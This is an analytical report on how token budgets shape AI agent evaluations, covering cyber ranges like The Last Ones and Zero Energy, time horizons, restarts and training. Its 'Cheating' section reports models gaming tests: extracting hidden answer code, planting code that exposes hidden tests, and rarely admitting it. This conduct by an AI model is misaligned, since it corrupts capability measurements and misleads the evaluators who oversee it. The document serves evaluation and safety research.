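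The averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam have margins of more than ten points either way, which suggests that the gain varied greatly between models. FrontierMath contributed only twelve problems, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the agent learned whether its answers were right and 8.3 points when it did not. On the other four tests, the gain was nearly the same in both conditions.

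In the cyber tests, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at the limit. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the end of its ability early in the attack, while Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model can't get further or that it has little of the test left to complete.

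AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, a much larger gain on software tasks than the table shows. The two results are compatible because they start from different budgets. The time limits in published TerminalBench results are equivalent to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens, depending on the task. McFadyen and colleagues measured their 1.3-point gain from the top of that range, while AISI measured from near the bottom, so most of the improvement came between 1 and 7 million tokens. AISI doesn't specify whether the 25% is in percentage points or relative to the starting score. An agent that ended at 66% would have started at 41% in the first case and 53% in the second.

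A claim about how much budget matters is therefore hard to use unless it gives the lowest and highest budgets compared. AISI's figure applies when judging whether a 1-million-token test understates an agent's software skills, while the much smaller figure applies when deciding whether to extend a SWE-Bench Pro test that already allows 16 million tokens.

### Cyber tasks solved only at large budgets

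In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that the usual budget limits had become too low for cyber tests. Until late 2025, models had tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical.

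Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' ability. AISI later found that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling, and the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per run. This trend must end eventually because success can't exceed 100%, and it may level off much earlier, so extending it beyond the tested budgets is a guess.

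AISI acknowledges that its study had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. The results also cover only cyber tasks, where an agent can often tell whether an exploit has worked. AISI notes that METR's results suggest some software tasks may not show the same continued gains.

### Time horizons depend on the budget

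Evaluators often summarize an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays experts to do most of its software tasks and records how long they take, then runs the agent six times on each task. It fits a curve in which success declines as tasks get longer:

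probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β describes how steeply success declines. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, a formula that METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 1 hour. A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

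The curve depends on the budget because a run that reaches its token limit counts as a failure. An evaluator can take one set of long runs, count only the successes that came within a given number of tokens, and refit the horizon for each budget. AISI did this for its cyber tasks and found that, at the frontier in mid-2026, the 80% horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

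The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be progressing. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. On a logarithmic scale, a 60% steeper trend means a doubling time about 37% shorter, so a horizon that doubled every 4.7 months at the small budget would double about every 2.9 months at the large one.

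The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, lists the longest task in the suite as 12 hours, so 14 hours probably lies outside the measured range. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for them. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six. AISI kept this small budget partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. A low limit can still be useful for comparing models over time, as long as readers don't treat the result as the most an agent can do.

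The same ratio of human time can be a large or small step in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, the rise from 2 to 14 hours reflects a real increase in difficulty, while a rise from 5 to 25 minutes might reflect very little.

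A time horizon also can't show whether an agent's chances improve during a run. Some analysts have treated the fitted curve as a survival curve, in which an agent risks a fatal mistake in each minute of human-equivalent work. Success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk would imply, so they inferred that the risk declines as the agent goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose the risk is constant within every task, at 1 per hour for half the tasks and 0.1 per hour for the other half. About 36% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 25% of the rest fail in the second, because most of the remaining attempts are on the safer tasks. The average failure rate falls although the risk doesn't decline within any task, just as the power law for repeated attempts can hold on average without holding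 for any single task.

### Human task time and tokens

Longer tasks generally need more tokens. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve the task, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^a

where c is a constant and a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. Rearranging it gives the longest task that fits within a budget B:

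longest task ≈ (B / c)^(1/a)

The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with less than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour. If c is 1.5 million and a is 1, a 10-minute task needs 250,000 tokens and a 10-hour task needs 15 million. A limit of 2.5 million tokens would not affect the 10-minute task, but every task longer than about 1 hour and 40 minutes would count as a failure. The evaluator would see a sharp drop in ability caused entirely by the limit. In practice, token needs vary widely around the trend, so the cut-off is gradual. This also helps explain why success rises smoothly with budget, since each increase brings a few more tasks within range.

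An evaluator shouldn't carry the constant over from one model to another. Mythos Preview succeeded on tasks of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens, which is at most about 310,000 tokens per human hour, a fifth of the figure above. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This also rises more steeply than its fitted exponent implies. With an exponent of 1, going from an hour to a 40-hour week multiplies the tokens by 40, while the rule of thumb multiplies them by 1,000. The relationship is good enough for a first guess at a limit, which the evaluator can then check against the runs.

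Many long tasks must also have failed for reasons other than a shortage of tokens. AISI's frontier horizon rose only sevenfold with 20 times the budget, and it would have risen at least 20-fold if tokens were the only obstacle.

### Limits that look like plateaus

A curve of success against token budget goes flat once every run has ended, even if something other than the budget ended them. Suppose a harness allows 50 million tokens but also stops every run after 100 turns, and each turn uses about 50,000 tokens. No run will get past about 5 million tokens, so the curve will be flat from there to the nominal limit. Time limits and a full context window have the same effect. To detect this, the evaluator needs to record why each run ended.

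McFadyen and colleagues found that when agents received no feedback, 34.5% of runs on TerminalBench used up their tokens, compared with 7.9% on SWE-Bench Pro. With feedback, only 0.3% of SWE-Bench Pro runs did, and nearly all the unsuccessful ones ended because the agent kept submitting equivalent answers. Most runs never used 30 million tokens, so the flat curve up to that budget shows that these agents, in this harness, ran out of new answers first. It doesn't show that using 30 million tokens on each task is useless, and a harness that pushed the agents towards different approaches might have given another result.

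A wasteful harness causes a different error by making the agent look weaker than it is at any fixed token limit. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a comparison of agent configurations that found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. If one harness uses ten times as many tokens as another for the same work, its success curve on a logarithmic token axis has the same shape but is shifted right by a factor of ten. Someone with the better harness would reach the same success rate with a tenth of the tokens, so a limit that seems safe in the test may not be safe elsewhere. For a dangerous ability, it is worth testing at least two harnesses.

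### How many runs are enough

Five runs per task may be enough to estimate an average over 100 tasks, but not to claim that an agent cannot carry out a particular attack. Five failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 45%.

The margin of error also has to reflect the choice of tasks. Five runs on one task are less informative than one run on each of five tasks, because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. METR estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its own data, first groups of related tasks, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task. Each sample gives a slightly different horizon, and the spread of these horizons gives the margin. The same method works for a success curve and its slope.

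Since long runs are expensive, evaluators should put repeats where they are most needed. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool, optstop, that stops repeating a task or group of tasks once the estimate is precise or has stopped changing. It requires more data when the success rate appears to be below 1%, because a single rare success may be what a safety test is meant to find. In AISI's trials, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without changing the scores. These trials used public tests such as sets of mathematics and science questions, so the savings may be smaller on long agent tasks, which usually have fewer repeats planned.

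### Cheating

An agent can also pass a test without having the ability that the test is meant to measure. METR (2026) had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it planted code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. The estimated 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

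| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, while AISI found a sevenfold difference between budgets of 2.5 and 50 million tokens. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and it regards all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

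None of the treatments is fully satisfactory. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the agent couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be wrong. Counting it as a success gives credit for an ability the agent hasn't shown. Leaving it out distorts the sample if agents cheat more on some tasks than on others, and it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. An evaluator should therefore calculate the curve twice, once counting cheating attempts as failures and once leaving them out. If the two curves differ greatly, the test can't support a precise conclusion.

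AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that the agent takes to reach its goal by a shortcut. Every model that AISI examined in its cyber tests tried to cheat. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Undetected cheating at these rates could raise a score by about as much as the larger budgets did on FrontierMath.

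To find cheating, AISI had a language model examine the full record of each run, and checked this monitor against examples people had identified. The monitor may still miss cases, so the rates are lower bounds. AISI also reviews records by hand before it publishes a capability result. The models didn't reliably acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time, so asking the agent can't replace checking the records.

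As with a weak verifier, the runs that succeed only near the budget limit most need checking. They also determine whether the success curve is still rising at that point, so an evaluator with little time should check them first.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More computation sometimes makes answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models of that year did worse when they reasoned for longer. In one, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by some irrelevant mathematics, and has to say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. When the researchers asked for longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. With irrelevant Python code in place of the mathematics, it fell to about 80%.

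The researchers also let the models choose how long to reason, and ranked five answers to each question by length. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, was right 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. This comparison is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model that is already confused may write more. R1 showed no such drop when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves.

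More reasoning did not always reduce accuracy. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate on the questions with Python code, and models kept their high accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests. The declines still show that an evaluator can't assume the largest budget gives the best result. But the tests covered only reasoning before a single answer, without tools, so they don't show that long agent runs usually lower performance.

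The success curve described above can't show such a decline, because a run that has produced a right answer counts as a success at every larger budget, even if the agent later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer in each run without feedback, success rates fell on most of their tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their right answers and the rates didn't change.

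Which score to use depends on the threat. An attacker who can test every exploit needs only one success at any point in the run, so the cumulative curve is appropriate. If nobody can tell which answer is right, the last answer is closer to what a user would get, so the evaluator should also plot how often the last answer is correct.

### Choosing a budget and reporting the result

A budget is large enough when increasing it would not change the assessor's conclusion. AISI is working on a definition of "minimum informative budgets", based on whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as the budget grows. For now, an evaluator can keep doubling the limit until the slope is close to zero within its margin of error and few failed runs end at a limit. A high limit adds little cost on easy tasks if runs stop at the first success. If the money runs out while the curve is still rising, the final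 score is only a lower bound.

Each model may have a token budget beyond which its performance levels off. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found this levelling off in every release period it examined, but the largest useful budget grew over time. A limit that was sufficient for last year's model therefore needs to be checked again for this year's.

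Irregular proposes using cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. Stopping at the lowest point avoids waste but can miss dangerous abilities. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If failed runs use their whole budget, each success takes about 40 million tokens at the smaller limit and at least 117 million at the larger one. Yet a test that stopped at the smaller limit would miss most of what the model can do. Cost per success is useful for judging whether an attack is affordable, but a safety test should continue past the budget where it is lowest.

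A reader who has to judge the risk needs the following information along with the curve:

- the limits on tokens, turns, time, money and submissions, and how many runs ended at each;
- which tokens the count includes, and the cost of anything else the agent used, such as computing time for experiments;
- the number and length of the tasks, the number of runs per task, and the margin of error;
- the harness, how it summarized old context, and whether the agent knew its budget;
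- what feedback the agent received, and whether a run was scored on its best answer or its last;
- how the evaluator looked for cheating, and the results under each way of scoring it;
- the slope at the limit, with a plain statement of whether success was still rising.

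## Separating trial-and-error from insight

A rising success curve shows that a larger budget helps an agent, but not how. The agent may simply be making more attempts, or it may be learning from its failures and making better ones. Four tests help distinguish these explanations.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models at the same budget | Whether a newer model gets further with the same resources | Whether the older model would catch up with a larger budget |
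| Compare budgets for one model | How much extra tokens add for that model | Whether the tokens pay for more tries or better ones |
| Split one budget into independent restarts | Whether the later part of a long run benefits from the earlier part | What the benefit consists of |
| Read the records of runs | How the agent chose its tries | Reasoning that the agent didn't write down |

### Comparing models and comparing budgets

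To compare models fairly, the evaluator keeps the tasks, the harness and the limit the same. A newer model may then score higher because it solves tasks the older one doesn't, solves the same tasks with fewer tokens, or solves them in a larger share of runs. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, efficiency and reliability. They count a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent runs solve it.

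McFadyen and colleagues estimated how reach, reliability and the number of output tokens needed for a solution changed between the oldest and newest models they tested, for tasks of average difficulty. On capture-the-flag tasks, reach rose by 49 percentage points and reliability by 22, while token use fell to about a quarter. On TerminalBench, reach rose by 25 points and reliability by 15, while token use fell by a third. On two of the six tests in this analysis, the newer models did not clearly use fewer tokens. They therefore attribute progress mainly to reach and reliability.

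A model may be able to solve a task classed as out of reach if it is given more attempts. Suppose an older model solves a task in 5% of its runs. In five runs, it has only a 2% chance of the two successes that the definition requires, so the evaluator will almost always record the task as out of reach. If a newer model solves it half the time, the task will probably count as newly reached, even though the older model would have had a 95% chance of solving it at least once in about 60 attempts.

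Having few runs also limits what a comparison can show. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI reports that a later version did so in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time.

Testing the same model with different token budgets separates the effect of budget from differences between models. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours on offensive cyber tasks with 2 million tokens, and 10.5 hours with 10 million. It also found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, giving this model five times the tokens lengthened its horizon about as much as ten months of progress in models would.

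A success rate that rises with budget doesn't show that the agent is learning as it goes, because blind trial and error can produce the same rise. Suppose a blindly guessing agent's chance of success per try varies across tasks, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to 1. After k tries at each task, it will have solved roughly those with a chance above 1/k, so each tenfold increase in tries adds about 17 percentage points to the share of tasks solved. This curve would look like the logarithmic trend that AISI found in its cyber tests.

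### Model and budget on The Last Ones

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Folkerts, Payne and colleagues tested seven models on two cyber ranges. On one of them, The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed with a limit of 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

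A full comparison needs figures for both models at both budgets. A 59% gain would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 to 15.6 steps, which is consistent with the average of 16 that AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives for runs of up to 100 million tokens. There is no figure for GPT-4o at 100 million tokens because AISI ran it only to 10 million.

| | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
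|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 steps | Not tested |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.8 steps | About 15.6 steps |

The difference between the two known corners, GPT-4o at the small budget and Opus 4.6 at the large one, is 13.9 steps. Changing the model first adds 8.1 steps, and the larger budget then adds 5.8, or 42% of the total. Changing the budget first requires a guess about what GPT-4o would have done with 100 million tokens. Call its average x. The interaction is the amount by which the larger budget helps Opus 4.6 more than GPT-4o:

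interaction = (15.6 − 9.8) − (x − 1.7) = 7.5 − x

The result depends heavily on the guess:

| Assumption about GPT-4o | x | Added by budget, if it changes first | Then added by model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gains nothing | 1.7 | 0 | 13.9 | 5.8 |
| It also gains 59% | 2.7 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| It also gains 5.8 steps | 7.5 | 5.8 | 8.1 | 0 |

The Decoder describes GPT-4o's curve as flattening early, so the first two rows are more plausible than the third. In those rows, the budget accounts for 0% to 7% of the improvement if it changes first and 42% if it changes second. The order matters because some of the improvement requires both a better model and more tokens, and that part is credited to whichever changes last. One convention is to average the two orders, which gives the budget 21% to 24%. This divides the credit fairly, but it hides the finding that about 5 of the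 13.9 steps required both changes.

The interaction also depends on the scale. In the second row, both models gain 59%, so the interaction is zero when measured in ratios but 4.8 when measured in steps. Steps also differ in difficulty. The best single run in the study by Folkerts and colleagues completed 22 of the 32 steps. They estimate that those 22 would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. (AISI later put the total at 20 hours.) The first 22 steps therefore take an expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the last ten about 48 minutes each. A count of steps may undervalue progress late in the attack, where most of the gains from the larger budget occurred.

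If a model has no figure for one of the token limits, an assessor can use an older model that has run at both. AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 fifteen runs of up to 10 million tokens and five of up to 100 million. It would be best to take both figures from the five longer runs, measuring progress at 10 million tokens and again at the end, since a lucky set of long runs would otherwise look like an effect of the budget.

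Evaluators can also compare models by estimating how many more tokens the weaker one would need to catch up. With 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Opus 4.6 gained about 6 steps from its last tenfold increase in tokens. If that trend continued, which nobody has tested, it would need roughly a billion tokens to match Mythos Preview.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones contains a route that its designers planted for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security and no planted route. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

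If an agent fails n times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. If Sol had also made 12 attempts and failed every time, its success rate could be as high as 25% by this rule, or 22% by exact calculation. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a success rate of at least 78%. The two ranges don't overlap, so Astra would clearly be better than Sol at this task with the budget it had.

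The result doesn't show that the task is impossible for Sol. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. To check this, AISI would have to give Sol a larger budget and see how far it gets.

With a large budget, the two Astra models also differ more in speed than in success rate. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median time to success of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Under a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have kept at least six of its 12 successes, and GPT-6 Astra at most five of its 11. A small budget would therefore turn the difference in speed into a difference in success rate.

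Tests of single skills had shown little sign of the gap between Sol and the Astra models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for Sol on individual network-attack tasks, and 100% and 85% respectively on finding and exploiting flaws. Small differences can add up over a long attack. An attack with ten consecutive steps, each with an 85% chance of success and no retries, would succeed only about 20% of the time. But Sol could retry failed steps, which should have made up for many of its mistakes. Its complete failure therefore suggests that it also lacked something retries couldn't supply within the budget, such as a way to find the route.

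Three features of the test limit what it shows about real attacks:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get them to do.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords or other credentials, but they started as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network. The test therefore doesn't show that they could break in from outside, and AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.
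- No security team was watching, so a failed try cost the agent only time and tokens. This favours trial and error.

None of these explains why Sol failed, assuming it had the same setup. The range also does not represent the best-defended networks. In its own tests, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack the fully hardened targets.

AISI also reported that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. The models had no internet access and there was no planted route, so they couldn't have looked up the answer. This is the best evidence so far that an agent's success on a long attack can depend on insight. But it is a description by people who read the records, and it doesn't show how much of the work was informed experiments. The median run lasted 15 hours, which is long enough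 for a great deal of ordinary trial and error as well.

### One long run or several restarts

Another test is to divide the budget of one long run among several shorter ones that share nothing. Let S(t) be the probability that a run solves a particular task within t tokens. With a total budget of B, one long run succeeds with probability S(B), and k independent runs succeed with probability

1 − (1 − S(B/k))^k

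Suppose an agent searches blindly, with the same small chance of success on every token however long it has been running. Its chance of succeeding within t tokens is then S(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) for some constant λ. The chance that k runs of B/k tokens all fail is (e^(−λB/k))^k = e^(−λB), which is also the chance that a single run of B tokens fails. Restarting makes no difference to such an agent because its earlier work doesn't improve its later chances.

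Comparing one long run with several short runs that use the same total number of tokens shows whether an agent gains more from continuing or from restarting. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time with 1 million tokens and 60% of the time with 10 million, ten separate short runs would produce at least one success only 40% of the time. The later part of its long runs must therefore be more productive than the beginning. If the rates were 10% and 30% instead, ten short runs would produce at least one success 65% of the time, which suggests that long runs often get stuck after a bad start.

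A long run can also do better simply because it prepares only once. If the agent needs 500,000 tokens to read the code before it can try anything, ten runs of 1 million tokens each use half their budget on reading, while one run of 10 million uses 5%. Making each short run much longer than this preparation reduces the problem. The evaluator should also apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results, because applying it to the average success rate would make restarts look better than they are.

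McFadyen and colleagues used runs they had already recorded to compare one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. The table gives averages for six models at the largest total budget on each test. The ten shorter runs count as a success if any one of them succeeds.

| Test | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten short runs overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
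| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Restarts helped most on the two question-and-answer tests. On the three tests where an agent works with files or runs programs, restarts became worthwhile only near the largest budget, when each short run had enough tokens to make progress.

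Newer models tended to gain less from restarts on all five tests. The trend was clearest on TerminalBench, where the newer model gained less in about 13 of the 15 pairs of models, and weakest on SWE-Bench Pro, where it gained less in about 10. This could partly be a ceiling effect, since a model that solves more tasks in one run leaves fewer for restarts to solve. But a ceiling can't explain why restarts sometimes led to fewer solved tasks. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all solved less of FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run, and the same was true of Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench.

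These reversals suggest that the newest models build on their earlier work during a long run, though the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The comparison may even be biased against long runs, because a long run that stopped early left most of its budget unused, while ten short runs could together use more of theirs. On three of the tests, more than 90% of failed runs stopped because the agent kept submitting the same answer.

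### Reading the record of a run

Suppose a program crashes on some messages and an agent has to find out why. One agent sends thousands of random messages and collects those that cause a crash. Another notices that the crashes all involve long messages, guesses that the program has room for 256 characters, and sends one message of 256 characters and one of 257. If only the longer one causes a crash, the agent has confirmed its guess. If both do, the guess was wrong.

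An evaluator can look for this difference by asking four questions about each series of tries:

1. Did the agent say beforehand what it expected, and could the result have contradicted it?
2. Did the result change what the agent tried next?
3. Would the run have gone about as well if the tries had come in a different order?
4. How many options did the agent have, and how many did it try before it succeeded?

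If one of N options works and an agent tries m of them in random order, it succeeds with probability m/N. With 200 options, an agent choosing blindly would succeed within ten tries 5% of the time. It would do so in three runs out of three only about once in 8,000 times, so chance is a poor explanation for that result.

The evaluator has to count tries rather than turns, since a single command can start a script that tests 10,000 passwords. A model's stated reasons may not be the real basis for its choice, and an explanation given after the result is especially weak evidence. Restarting the agent from the middle of a run with one observation changed is a stronger check. In the example above, the evaluator could make the program crash at 512 characters instead. An agent that tests hypotheses should change its next try in response, while one working through a fixed list would continue down the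 list.

Success on the first try doesn't prove insight in the everyday sense, because the agent may remember the solution from its training data. The distinction matters little when choosing a cap, since a cap won't stop the agent in either case, but it matters when predicting how well the agent will do against an unfamiliar target. Reading the record can also reveal that the agent cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. METR believes that the prompts in the harness can affect how often this happens, so a change of harness is a reason to read the new records.

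### Persistence as a skill

How much a larger budget helps depends on the model, so the results above don't support treating the effect of the model as insight and the effect of the budget as trial and error. Opus 4.6 gained about six steps on The Last Ones from ten times the tokens, while GPT-4o would probably have gained very little. AISI likewise found that recent models could make use of budgets at which older ones levelled off.

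McFadyen and colleagues measured how well models use a larger budget by the rise in success per tenfold increase in tokens, starting from the budget at which a model first solves more than 5% of the tasks. On capture-the-flag tasks, the rise was steeper for newer models in almost every comparison. It was also clearly steeper for newer models on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but the other three tests showed little or no trend. The ability to use a large budget well therefore improves more on some tasks than on others. It seems to matter most where an agent can act, see what happens and try something else.

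The skill of persisting productively probably has several parts: remembering what has failed, recognizing a dead end, thinking of a really different approach, and checking whether it worked. Each part requires judgment, even if the overall process looks like trial and error. An agent can keep trying without having this skill. Bai and colleagues saw something like this in their software tests, where models used the most tokens on tasks that they all failed.

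Some of the skill may, however, come from the harness, which can help the model remember earlier work by summarizing old context. AISI's comparison of old and new models in the same type of harness suggests that much of the difference comes from the model, but a better harness might still give an older model some of the same ability.

Feedback can also contribute to the gains from repeated submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when agents learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 when they didn't. A correct answer counted in both conditions, so feedback helped mainly by keeping agents working after a wrong one. They typically kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions. On FrontierMath, the corresponding gains were 7.5 and 5.3 points, mostly within the first three submissions. A large gain from being told only "right"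 or "wrong" suggests that the agent depends on trial and error and judges its own answers poorly.

For an assessor, productive persistence is one of the model's abilities, even though it appears only at large budgets. Capping the budget can suppress it, but doesn't make a new model perform like an old one. With 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 still completed nearly six times as many steps as GPT-4o.

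### How training turns search into first-try ability

What an agent can find only by searching today, a later model may do at once, because developers use the results of search as training material. The clearest example comes from the board game Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind describe AlphaGo Zero, which combines a neural network with a search. The network looks at a position and suggests promising moves, and the search explores where those moves lead. The system improves in a loop:

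1. It plays games against itself, using the search to choose each move.
2. The search usually picks better moves than the network would have picked alone.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose, and who won the game.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which then find still better moves.

The finished system was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. When the network chose each move from a single evaluation of the board, without search, its rating was 3,055. Search therefore still added more than 2,000 points. But training had made the network alone nearly as strong as the complete AlphaGo system that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144 with search.

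*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training can substitute for search in a simpler game, Hex. With ten times as much computation in training, a program could reach the same playing strength using about a fifteenth of the computation during play. A hundred times as much training would reduce the computation needed during play by a factor of about 225, as long as there was that much search left to remove. A program is trained once but searches in every game, so the extra training saves more computation the more the program is used. There is no reason to expect the same rate for language-model agents, whose tasks are far more varied than Hex and often lack a perfect verifier.

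Language models learn in a similar way when developers train them with reinforcement learning and a verifier. The model produces many answers to a problem, the verifier checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. An answer that appeared in one attempt out of 50 before training may appear in most attempts afterward.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they compared models' performance in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts, often dozens or hundreds. The researchers concluded that training had mostly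 made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while making them less likely to find some others.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Before training, a model solves half of its problems 20% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
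|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

Two replies dispute the conclusion. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that with many attempts the original models often reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Yona and colleagues found the same weakness in the experiment on repeated attempts. When Wen, Liu and colleagues required both the reasoning and the answer to be correct, as judged by a language model, the trained model stayed ahead on difficult mathematics problems even with many attempts. As in the earlier experiment, faulty reasoning matters less for the programming results.

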